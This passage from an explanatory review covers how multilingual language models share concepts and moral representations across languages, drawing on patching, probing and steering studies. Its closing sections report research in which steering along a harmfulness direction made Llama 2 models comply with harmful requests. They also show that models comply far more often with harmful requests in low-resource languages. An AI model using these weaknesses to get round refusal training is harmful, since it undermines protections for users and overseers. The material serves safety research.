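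To check whether the example was typical, the researchers compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 300 features are active on the English paragraph, 300 on the Chinese one and 200 on both, the overlap is 200 / 400 = 0.5. Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

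### Changing the meaning but not the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether meaning and language can vary separately. They gave the 32-layer model Llama-2 7B pairs of translation prompts. For example, one prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs.

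| Layer at which they copied | Most likely answer to the lemon prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying at layers 12 to 16 changed the output language but not the meaning. At those layers, the last token apparently carries the output language but not yet the word to translate.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers copied hidden states at the word to be translated, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all later ones. The lemon prompt then produced the Chinese word for "book", as long as the copying started no later than layer 15. This could be because the copied states hold a meaning independent of German, or because they hold a specifically German "book" that the model can translate into Chinese.

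Dumas and colleagues distinguished between these by averaging the hidden states from several prompts about the same concept, each with a different pair of languages. If meaning and language are independent, each hidden state is roughly a sum:

hidden state = concept part + language part

Suppose the concept part is (3, 0) and the language parts are (0, 2) for German, (0, −3) for Spanish and (0, 1) for Russian. The language parts cancel in the average, leaving only the concept, (3, 0). If meaning and language were inseparable, the average would be a mixture that the model could not use.

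Patching in the average of the hidden states from five input languages raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not, so the benefit came from combining languages. The same improvement appeared in Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and Aya models. One weakness is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so the average included the hidden state for the word the model had to produce.

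*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) later removed this weakness. It applied the method to 398 nouns in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. The averages inserted into each prompt excluded English and both of that prompt's languages. For most language pairs, the model still produced the intended word at least as often as in ordinary translation, even early in pretraining.

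Their manual check of the answers qualifies the claim that averaging improves translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model translated it as "avocado", while the patched model gave the expected "attorney". Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging favours the sense the languages share and loses the one specific to French. The patched model therefore gave the expected answer without having become better at translating.

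A model can represent a concept similarly across languages and still encode which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained classifiers to identify about 200 languages from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. In the layers they highlight, the hidden states of 98 to 99 per cent of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences were closest to the average for their own language, even though the sentences were translations of one another.

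Martins and Dunn present this as a challenge to the idea of language-neutral middle layers, though they accept that shared concepts may exist there too. Both results are what we would expect from the sum above. Averaging many sentences in one language cancels their differences in content and leaves mainly the language part, so the distance to that average is weak evidence of whether the concept parts match. The results do show that a low similarity between an English and a Chinese hidden state may reflect only the difference in language.

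### Whether the shared space leans towards English

Patching cannot show whether the shared representation is neutral between languages, because averaging over languages would work just as well if a model converted every word into something close to English before translating it.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their key decisions in a space close to English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared earlier for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on the most languages. The words that appeared in English first were often nouns and verbs. In the Llama and Aya models,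 words such as "the" and "on" seldom did.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models to write about particular topics in other languages. Directions built from English sentences worked better than those built from sentences in the output language. The researchers interpret this as further evidence of an English-centred space, since in a universal space, directions from any language should work about equally well. But models learn from far more English than any other language, so a direction built from English sentences may be a less noisy estimate of a language-neutral concept.

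The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared several ways of assigning a language to the same hidden states. The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than did a method that compares each hidden state with typical hidden states for each language. There is no independent way to establish which is right. One reason for the difference could be that the logit lens has to express every hidden state as a word, even if the state represents a concept that belongs to no language. Lindsey and colleagues found that the shared features for largeness in Claude often have a stronger direct effect on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which would make multilingual features look English under the logit lens.

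Models with other training data provide a more direct test. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models. Translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. In the Llama models, which were trained mostly on English, hidden states in the middle layers were closer to English words even for Chinese text. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, they were closer to Chinese words even for English text. BLOOM, whose training data are more balanced, had no clearly dominant language in these layers, but its hidden states for translations were still similar.

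Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, without English. Its features were still most multilingual in the middle layers. The shared space therefore does not depend on English, although in a mostly English model it is probably closer to English than to other languages. Dumas and colleagues suggest that Western cultural biases could spread to other languages through such a space, which is a greater concern for moral words than for words like "lemon".

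### Model size and languages with little training text

Larger models seem to share more across languages, but the wording of a text still strongly influences how they represent it. *Beyond Language* (2026) compared the similarities between hidden states in five models with the pattern expected if only the concept mattered. The correlation rose with model size, from 0.10 to 0.20. The correlation with the pattern expected if only surface form mattered was much higher, at about 0.43 to 0.53.

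How far a model shares concepts across languages also depends on its training data. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports almost no sharing of concepts between English and Mandarin in GPT-2, which learned mostly from English, and more in multilingual Llama and Qwen models. EuroLLM largely failed to translate to or from Welsh and Swahili, which were not in its training data. Its translation of languages that made up a small share of the data, such as Estonian and Finnish, improved in the last tenth of training. The data in that period included texts translated between many languages, not just to and from English. Körner and colleagues suspect that these texts helped, but the quality of the other training data changed at the same time.

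A similar ranking appears for the assistant character that chat models normally adopt, which is a more abstract concept than a noun. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the directions for this character across languages. The English direction was most similar to those for languages with plentiful training text, less similar for languages with a moderate amount, and least similar for languages with little. The gap narrowed in later layers but did not disappear.

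Some of the difficulty arises before the model reaches the shared stage. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models often received Arabic words in small fragments and used the first few layers to reassemble them. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared ways of splitting text into tokens. In layers 0 to 8, a vocabulary designed for 5 languages produced much more similar representations across languages than one designed for 419. In layers 9 to 15, similarity was high with both. A cross-language test that reads only an early layer could therefore miss a concept that the model shares across languages.

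*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared an English model with separate models for Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic, which have little training text. It measured how similarly two models arrange the same sentences. Matching translations scored 0.39 to 0.58 higher than shuffled ones, about the same gap as for widely used languages, so languages with little training text are not inherently harder to match. Similarity did increase with the amount of training text. Texts in different languages seem to lead models to similar patterns of meaning. But two models can have the same pattern in differently oriented spaces, so a direction from one would not necessarily work in the other. Only a model that learns several languages together can put them in the same space.

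A feature that is active in several languages need not represent a concept. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the most consistently shared features included ones for end-of-sentence punctuation and for phrases that introduce an answer. It also found that sharing varied greatly between model families.

### Why concrete words are an easy case

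Translation experiments need a correct answer, so researchers often choose words such as "lemon" that have a clear dictionary translation. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026), for example, uses 101 words from the Swadesh list, a collection of basic vocabulary that linguists use to compare languages. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts, and no language-specific ones such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Körner and colleagues included abstract nouns such as "poverty", but still scored each answer against a single expected translation.

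Studies disagree about whether abstract concepts are harder to match across languages. *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (2023) compared 83 concepts across translated texts and found that concrete concepts were more stable than abstract ones. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that abstract concepts tended to align better than concrete ones inside multilingual models. These results may be compatible, because languages can divide up an abstract subject differently while a model still gives similar representations to two words that a dictionary lists as equivalents.

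Researchers can disagree about which moral words are equivalent across languages. The usual Chinese word for "consent", 同意, also means agreeing with someone's opinion. If researchers patched the concept of consent into a Chinese translation prompt and the model answered 同意, they could not tell whether it had carried over the idea of giving permission or only that of agreement. Averaging over languages would not help, because it could remove the part of the meaning that distinguishes one language's idea of consent or fairness from another's. The envelope story also contains no word for unfairness that researchers could translate or patch. Testing it requires a representation of the whole situation, and the experiments on single nouns do not show that models share such representations across languages.

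## Comparing moral representations across languages

A model that uses one internal concept of largeness for English, French and Chinese could still have a separate concept of unfairness for each language. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.1 on moral sentences in one language, English or Chinese, and tested them on the other. They concluded that the model has "language-agnostic" moral representations. Their results are less uniform than that phrase suggests, and poor transfer could have causes other than separate representations.

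### Testing English probes on Chinese sentences

Hu and colleagues divided each of five moral foundations (all but liberty) into virtues and violations, giving ten concepts. They took words for each concept from an English and a Chinese moral dictionary. For example, "compassion" is listed under care virtues and "traitor" under loyalty violations. For each word, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a neutral opening and two matching alternative endings, one virtuous and one bad. Virtue words had to appear in the virtuous ending and violation words in the bad one. In one pair set in an animal shelter, the speaker either shows compassion and volunteers or shows apathy and ignores the animals. The dataset has 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese samples.

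For each concept, the researchers trained one probe on English hidden states and another on Chinese ones. A probe for fairness violations had to tell them apart from samples of the other nine concepts. Detecting any moral topic, which would have been enough for Reblitz-Richardson's comparisons with neutral sentences, would not help here. Hu and colleagues then tested the probes on the other language and calculated a transfer discrepancy:

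transfer discrepancy = accuracy from English to Chinese − accuracy from Chinese to English

The paper reports a discrepancy of −0.28 for care. The minus sign means that the Chinese probe transfers better to English than the English probe does to Chinese. For example, hypothetical accuracies of 55 per cent for the English probe on Chinese sentences and 83 per cent for the Chinese probe on English sentences would give 0.55 − 0.83 = −0.28.

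The discrepancy measures how unequal the two transfer accuracies are. It is zero whether both are 0.90 or both are 0.52, which is barely better than guessing. The paper's text gives the discrepancies as numbers but describes the accuracies only in words.

| Concept | Transfer discrepancy | Transfer as the paper describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity violations | Smaller than 0.06 | Good in both directions |
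| Care, virtues and violations | −0.28 | Better from Chinese to English |
| Loyalty violations | −0.29 | Better from Chinese to English |
| Fairness virtues | Negative, no figure given | Better from Chinese to English |
| Authority virtues | 0.22 | Better from English to Chinese |
| Sanctity virtues | 0.30 | Better from English to Chinese |
| Fairness violations, loyalty virtues, authority violations | Smaller than 0.06 | Poor in both directions |

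Only one of the ten concepts, sanctity violations, transferred well in both directions. Three, including fairness violations, transferred poorly in both.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to cultural differences. They suggest that the Chinese representation of care includes 仁 (*ren*), the Confucian virtue of benevolence, and is therefore broad enough to cover English examples, while the English representation is too narrow to cover Chinese ones. They propose that betrayal works the same way, because the Chinese concept also covers duties to the family and the group. For fairness violations, they suggest that the English concept of cheating is about breaking rules, while the Chinese concept is about relationships and face.

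In these explanations, a lopsided result is a sign that one language's concept contains the other's. Under the researchers' definition, that reading requires both accuracies to be clearly above chance, but they write that the English probes in this group fail on Chinese text. If the probes' accuracy there is close to chance, the discrepancy is little evidence of which concept is broader.

### What the successful transfer could consist of

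The paper also reports a single probe that chooses among all ten concepts. Its accuracy peaked at 66 per cent in English and about 63 per cent in Chinese, against 10 per cent for guessing. Hu and colleagues take the Chinese figure as a sign of strong alignment between the languages. But they trained the English and Chinese versions of this probe separately, so two unrelated sets of representations could produce the same figures. Only testing a probe in the language it wasn't trained on gives evidence about whether the model shares representations between the two.

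A probe can transfer well without detecting a specific moral concept. For example, a probe for sanctity violations that detects only whether a sentence describes something bad would accept every sanctity violation. Of the other nine concepts, it would correctly reject the five virtues and wrongly accept the four violations. If half the test sentences are sanctity violations and the rest are spread evenly over the other concepts, its accuracy would be (1 + 5/9) / 2, or 78 per cent. A shared direction for good and bad could therefore produce fairly good transfer for any of the ten concepts. Liga and colleagues found such a general evaluation signal in English.

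Some evidence suggests that this partly explains the result for sanctity violations. When Hu and colleagues steered the model towards virtue along any of the five foundations, the signal for sanctity violations fell, and they called it a "universal negative pole". This representation may be closer to general badness than to impurity in particular. When asked to describe the steering directions in words, the model described the one for authority as justice and the one for loyalty partly as respect for autonomy, although loyalty and autonomy often conflict. Sanctity violations, the only concept that transferred well in both directions, may thus be the least specific of the ten.

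### Word lists, cultures and thresholds

Poor transfer is no easier to interpret. The Chinese dictionary is not a translation of the English one, because its makers wanted to include concepts particular to Chinese culture. As a result, the same label covers different kinds of behaviour in the two datasets:

| Label | English sample | Chinese sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness violation | Arguing for unequal pay | Praising colleagues while belittling them |
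| Loyalty virtue | Praising the value of collectives | An official refusing bribes |
| Authority violation | Spreading heresies | Leading a demonstration against a new policy |

Someone who learned the labels from the English column would misclassify much of the Chinese column, even if they knew both languages perfectly. For example, an English reader would probably label the story of the official who refuses bribes as fairness, but it is labeled as loyalty in the Chinese data. The Chinese fairness probe may therefore have learned to reject such stories, and the English one to accept them. A model would fail this test even if it represented bribery identically in both languages.

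The difference between the lists is partly cultural, but the probes can't show how much, because dictionary makers choose which words to include and where to file them. If Chinese speakers also think of incorruptibility as a form of loyalty, the mismatch reflects a difference between communities, but if they would call it honesty or fairness, it reflects the dictionary makers' choice. The size of the lists may matter too. If the Chinese probes were trained on all the available sentences, they had 2.6 times as many as the English probes, probably covering a wider variety of situations, which could help them transfer better. That would fit the results for care and loyalty violations but not those for authority and sanctity virtues, where the English probes did better.

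A third cause is the probe's threshold. A probe trained only on English may give weight to numbers that encode language, because doing so doesn't reduce its accuracy in English. Suppose it gives English fairness violations a score of 2 and all other English sentences −2, with the threshold at 0. If being in Chinese adds 3 to every score, Chinese violations score 5 and other Chinese sentences score 1. The probe then classifies every Chinese sentence as a fairness violation, and its accuracy on a balanced test falls to 50 per cent, even though every violation still scores higher than every other sentence.

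The Chinese probe might give little weight to language and remain accurate on English. The transfer discrepancy would then be 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, the largest gap possible unless a probe does worse than chance, even though the model represents unfairness identically in both languages. The AUC would be 1 in both directions because it depends only on how the sentences rank, not on the threshold, but Hu and colleagues report only accuracy.

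A better test would use the same sentences in both languages, half of them written first in English and half first in Chinese, with human translators checking the result. Native speakers of each language would label their own version without seeing the other labels. The researchers would also need a baseline for new vocabulary within one language, such as training on sentences built from half of the English dictionary and testing on the other half. Together, these controls would separate the explanations:

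| Reason for poor transfer | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Different word lists | The probe also fails on English sentences with unfamiliar dictionary words, or transfers well once the sentences are translations |
| Different meanings in the two communities | Speakers label translations differently, and the probe's errors fall on those sentences |
| A badly placed threshold | Accuracy is low but the AUC is high |
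| Separate representations | Speakers agree on the labels and the probe handles new English words, but the AUC is still low across languages |

*Double Trouble* (2026) found that adding a second language to a model's training changes where English concepts lie relative to one another, most strongly in the middle layers. It recommends comparing any disagreement between languages with the disagreement that remains between models trained on the same language. It also warns that successfully aligning two spaces on some concepts does not show that other concepts keep the same relationships. A good match for sanctity violations would therefore not be evidence of a match for fairness.

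### Earlier comparisons

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues extended the moral direction of Schramowski and colleagues from English to Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They machine-translated questions such as "Should I smile at somebody?" and used vectors from XLM-R, a multilingual model, to place the verbs on a scale from bad to good. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.86 in English and Chinese, 0.81 in German, 0.77 in Arabic and 0.74 in Czech.

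Within XLM-R, the scores for different languages correlated at 0.78 to 0.95. The researchers also tested five separate models, each trained mainly on one language, and the scores of these models correlated at 0.86 to 0.92. Models with no common internal space thus produced scores about as similar as those for different languages within one model. Most people who write about killing and smiling rate them the same way in any language, so similar scores are to be expected whether or not a model has a shared representation. A probe that works in a language it was not trained on is therefore stronger evidence of a shared representation than similar scores are.

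The scores also depended heavily on individual words. In film subtitles, XLM-R scored the English phrase "Pure poison" at −0.69 but its German equivalent, "Pures Gift", at 0.65, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English word "gift". The German for "I'll strangle you!" scored 0.90, close to the top of the scale. The researchers looked for the sentence pairs with the largest differences, so these are extreme cases, but a representation of harm that was independent of words should not produce them.

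Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, made a much larger comparison, covering seven values, 16 languages and three families of chat models. They machine-translated pairs of English texts into the other 15 languages. One pair, about common-sense morality, contrasts exposing the truth about an employee who spreads fake news with covering it up. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each value in each language, and counted a pair as correctly recognised if the direction gave the better text the higher score.

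This design avoids two of the problems in the later English–Chinese study because the sentences have the same content in every language and the score has no threshold. If Chinese text shifts all scores by 3, the comparison between the two members of a pair stays the same.

Even the smallest models recognised more than 65 per cent of pairs in every language in their training data, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BLOOMZ-7B1, the model with the most balanced training data, exceeded 81 per cent in 10 of 12 such languages. Directions for the same value were most similar across languages in the middle layers, as for ordinary concepts. Similarity also varied with each language's share of the training data. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose training text was about 90 per cent English, the English directions differed somewhat from those of the other languages. In BLOOMZ-7B1,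 the languages with the least training text were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa. These four were least similar to the other languages, but Tamil was close to the related Telugu, and Swahili to the related Chichewa.

The researchers found that directions transferred better from languages with plentiful training text to those with little than the other way round. The pattern was clear in the Llama and Qwen models. In BLOOMZ it was largely confined to the languages with the very least text. Their measure of transfer partly builds in this result, however, because it subtracts the accuracy that the target language achieves with its own direction:

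transferability from A to B = accuracy from A to B − accuracy within B

Suppose the English direction classifies 90 per cent of English pairs and 75 per cent of Swahili pairs correctly, while the less precise Swahili direction classifies 70 per cent of Swahili pairs and 80 per cent of English pairs correctly. Transferability is then +5 points from English to Swahili (75 − 70) and −10 points from Swahili to English (80 − 90), so English appears to be the useful source, although the Swahili direction was more accurate in the other language. The transfer discrepancy is −5 points (75 − 80), which favours Swahili. Xu, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that differences in starting accuracy may exaggerate the pattern they found, and report a further analysis in which these differences do not fully explain it. The example shows that their finding of transfer out of English and the later finding of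 transfer out of Chinese need not contradict each other.

Some of the seven values are also only loosely moral. The utilitarianism data rank pairs of experiences by pleasantness, such as getting free milkshakes and buying a large one. The fairness data pair stereotypes with their opposites, labeling a mother cooking in the kitchen unfair and a mother doing yardwork fair. A direction learned from such pairs could transfer perfectly across languages without detecting anything wrong in how the foreman divided the bonus. The main results average over all seven values, including toxicity, where swear words reveal many of the labels.

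The same researchers tested whether a harmfulness direction from English influences the model in other languages, by using it to make Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the English direction raised the average compliance rate in 11 other languages from 6 to 94 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when each language's own direction was used. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the English direction raised it from 10 to 79 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for each language's own. This is good evidence that these languages share whatever the direction controls. But the experiment measured only compliance, so the shared mechanism may be one for refusing requests rather than for making moral judgments.

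### Newer studies with parallel texts

Few studies have tested steering with moral directions across languages. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which steered models on English scenarios, called it an open question whether its directions would work in another language. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, partly answer this question with a large set of parallel dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, wrote the dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*. Each offers one choice that upholds one of 12 Chinese social values, such as justice, equality or the rule of law, and another that sacrifices it for short-term or personal gain. Two reviewers kept 14,400 of 19,200 dilemmas, and language students checked translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic.

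Steering with difference-in-means directions computed from the Chinese versions of these choices increased agreement with the value-upholding choice in all five other languages. The researchers cautiously describe this as a sign of partial sharing. This is a better test than one with separate dictionaries because every language has the same dilemmas. It also does not rely on English as the source.

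This result is weaker evidence for a shared concept of justice. All 12 contrasts oppose a principle to some form of gain, so the directions may have a large common part that separates public-spirited from selfish behaviour. As in the questionnaire experiments on moral foundations, a direction that raised all ratings would also pass the test. It would help to steer justice dilemmas with the direction for dedication. If that worked as well as the direction for justice, the effect would not be specific to justice. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) steered a Qwen model on a values questionnaire translated into Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, but its cross-lingual results are averages over ten values, so they don't show whether the effect is specific to each value.

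Translation could remove moral content from parallel texts. Skórski (2026) tested this in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate into Polish about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation. Skórski then trained separate classifiers on the English and Polish versions, using vectors from LaBSE, a model designed to give translations similar vectors. The AUC for fairness fell from 0.776 in English to 0.771 in Polish on Reddit, and from 0.843 to 0.830 on Twitter. The largest loss overall was 0.019, for authority on Twitter.

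Skórski's result suggests that translation noise alone would be too small to explain a large failure of transfer, at least between English and Polish. It is not evidence that a chat model has one representation for both languages, because Skórski trained a new classifier for each. Skórski attributes the larger loss for authority to differences in how Polish people express it. The data can't support that explanation, because no Polish speaker wrote or labelled the posts, which were all translated from English with their English labels.

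Sparse autoencoder features would allow a more detailed comparison, since researchers could check whether the same feature is active on an English story and its Chinese translation. Work on features across languages has so far focused on things other than morality. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looked for features specific to one language, and earlier research it cites found shared features for grammar. A study of moral features would need to rule out features that respond to each language's word for "morally", such as those Liga and colleagues found in English. The envelope story and its translation would be suitable, since neither needs to contain a moral word.

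### When perfect overlap would be a mistake

All these studies count transfer between languages as a success. That is reasonable for "lemon", but two communities may mean different things by words that are both translated as "fair". Suppose Tom works six days on a roof and Anna three, and the foreman splits a $600 bonus equally. People in one community might call this fair because the shares are equal, while people in another might call it unfair because Tom did twice the work and should get $400 to Anna's $200. A model with a single representation for both words would misunderstand at least one community, and a probe's failure to transfer would reflect a real difference in meaning.

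Both communities may instead mean the same thing by "fair", that people get what they are due, and disagree about what Tom and Anna are due. In that case, the model should have one representation of fairness and encode the disagreement elsewhere, for instance in its representation of each community's standards, so poor transfer would again be a defect.

A conversation between the two sides could help decide which description is right. Suppose they agree that $300 each is an equal division and not a proportional one. If they see nothing left to argue about, they were using their words for different things. If they still argue about whether Anna ought to get $300, they are giving different answers to the same question. Real moral words may fall between these cases, with a shared core meaning but different habits of application. Measuring hidden states cannot replace this inquiry, because researchers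 need its result to know how much overlap to expect.

This difficulty affects how researchers should score their experiments. If English and Chinese speakers agree on 90 of 100 translated stories, and the Chinese versions keep their English labels, a model that applies the English concept everywhere can score 100 per cent in Chinese, while a model that follows Chinese usage perfectly scores only 90 per cent. Skórski uses labels inherited from English, as do Xu, Dong and colleagues. Both studies acknowledge that their data therefore cannot show how the communities differ.

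Training can also create overlap artificially. Hämmerl and colleagues examined a version of XLM-R trained to give translated sentences similar vectors. Its moral scores agreed more closely between languages than any model's scores agreed with human ratings. The researchers concluded that this training had more or less removed cultural differences. The differences between languages in their other models were not a sign of cultural understanding either, because they did not match the differences between people's answers to a moral questionnaire in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. A model can therefore be wrong either by treating languages alike or by treating them differently in ways that correspond to no community. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a combination of the two, in which changing the language alters models' judgments but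 does not make the moral ideas behind them more local.

Successful steering raises the same problem. The Chinese social values include freedom and democracy, and the dilemmas that define them come from topics in *People's Daily*. If a direction built from them changes a model's answers in English, it may be carrying over a Chinese sense of "democracy" that many English speakers would not accept as what they mean by the word. The reverse can happen with a direction built from English data. In both cases, the experiment would show higher scores in the second language.

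Researchers can reduce this difficulty by testing the parts of a moral concept separately. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of English and Chinese moral stories, has separate ratings for equality and proportionality, where many studies have a single category for fairness. Researchers could likewise train one probe to detect whether shares are equal and another to detect whether they match the work each person did, then test both across languages. Speakers can agree on these facts even if they disagree about what is fair, so a probe's failure to transfer could not come from a difference in values. The story of the envelope could then be used to test whether a model recognises unfairness. Anna and Tom did equal work, so equality and proportionality both require $300 each, and the model should be able to recognise the unfairness in either language, whichever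 standard that language's speakers prefer.

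## Whether models recognise harm in the same way in every language

Researchers know more about harm than about any other moral concept in multilingual models, because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and want the refusals to hold in every language. In this research, a "harmful" request is one that asks for help with something dangerous or illegal, which is narrower than the care foundation. Compliance rates alone, such as those that Xu, Dong and colleagues measured, do not show whether a model uses the same concept of harm in every language. A model that refuses a dangerous request in both English and Chinese may recognise the danger in both, or it may only have learned to answer such requests with an apology.

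### Judging a request harmful and declining it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a model's judgment of harm and its refusal at different points in the prompt. A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. They read the hidden state at the last token of the request and at the last of these fixed tokens. They compared harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered with cases where it made a mistake, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one.

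The model's mistakes show that its hidden state mainly reflects whether a request is harmful at the end of the request, and how the model will respond a few tokens later. When the model answered a harmful request, the hidden state at the end of the request was close to those for harmful requests it refused. After the fixed tokens, it was close to those for harmless requests the model answered. When the model refused a harmless request, the hidden state was first close to those for harmless requests it answered, then to those for harmful requests it refused. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

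Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt for which the directions should have different effects. They described a user who wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No", but it answers "Certainly" when the harm direction is added, so that direction does more than make words of refusal more likely.

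With the refusal direction added, the model still answers "No" about the cake. Its judgment may be unchanged, or the direction may only make negative words more likely. A version about making a bomb supports the second explanation, because there the direction changes the correct "Certainly" to "No". A direction that made requests seem more harmful would not have done so. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accepted that the direction may only elicit words of refusal, and left open whether models have any higher-level concept of declining.

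### Why parallel directions can coexist with poor separation

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages and, for each language, computed the difference between a model's mean activations on the harmful requests and on the harmless ones. The resulting directions were nearly parallel across languages. Intervening with a direction from English, German, Chinese or Thai changed how often models refused in the other languages, although the effect was less consistent in Yoruba.

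The models' behaviour was much less uniform. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2 per cent of the harmful requests in English, 12 per cent in Chinese, 29 per cent in Korean and 83 per cent in Yoruba. To find out why, the researchers measured how well harmful and harmless requests separate in each language, using the silhouette score:

score = (distance to the other group − distance to own group) / the larger of the two

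Each distance is an average from one request to the others. If the distances are 4 and 2, the score is 0.5. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Average silhouette score | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

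Two languages can have parallel harm directions even if the model separates harmful from harmless requests poorly in one of them, because a cosine ignores how long the directions are and how much individual requests vary. Suppose the average hidden state in English is (0, 0) for harmless requests and (4, 0) for harmful ones, while in another language the averages are (0, 5) and (1, 5). The directions from harmless to harmful are (4, 0) and (1, 0), so their cosine is 1. If individual requests follow a bell curve around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses when the first number exceeds 2, it will refuse about 98 per cent of harmful requests in English but only about 16 per cent in the other language.

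The silhouette score does not directly measure how well a model recognises harm. In Llama, Yoruba scores higher than German, although the model complied with only 3.5 per cent of harmful requests in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests lying close together, even though they are not well separated from the harmless ones.

The parallel directions are also better evidence about refusing than about judging harm. Wang and colleagues built them from harmful requests that the model tended to refuse. They read the hidden states after the end of the request, which Zhao and colleagues found reflect the coming response. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as covering a stage after the model identifies harm.

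### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba clearly has few resources for training language models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more such languages. In English, the silhouette score was 0.356 and the model complied with 5 per cent of the harmful requests.

| Language | Silhouette score | Share of harmful requests the model complied with | Same share after adding the English direction |
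|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 0.88 | 0.41 |

Ivanova concludes that the English direction has a limited ability to produce refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. Compliance remains much higher in these languages, but it also started much higher, and its fall of 47 percentage points in Bashkir is twice the fall in Belarusian. The bell-curve model gives a fairer comparison. Under this model, reducing Belarusian compliance from 0.24 to 0.01 requires the requests' scores to move by about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for Bashkir and 1.6 for Tajik. If this simple model is roughly right, the English direction is about as effective in all three languages, but harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik start much further from the point at which the language model refuses.

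At the layer that Ivanova used, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with it. Adding the English direction still more than halved compliance in Bashkir. The cosine depends on how harmful Bashkir requests differ from harmless ones, while steering tests how later layers respond to a hidden state that has been shifted in the English direction. Those layers can produce a refusal in Bashkir after such a shift, even if Bashkir requests rarely cause the shift themselves. The choice of layer also matters, because the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25.

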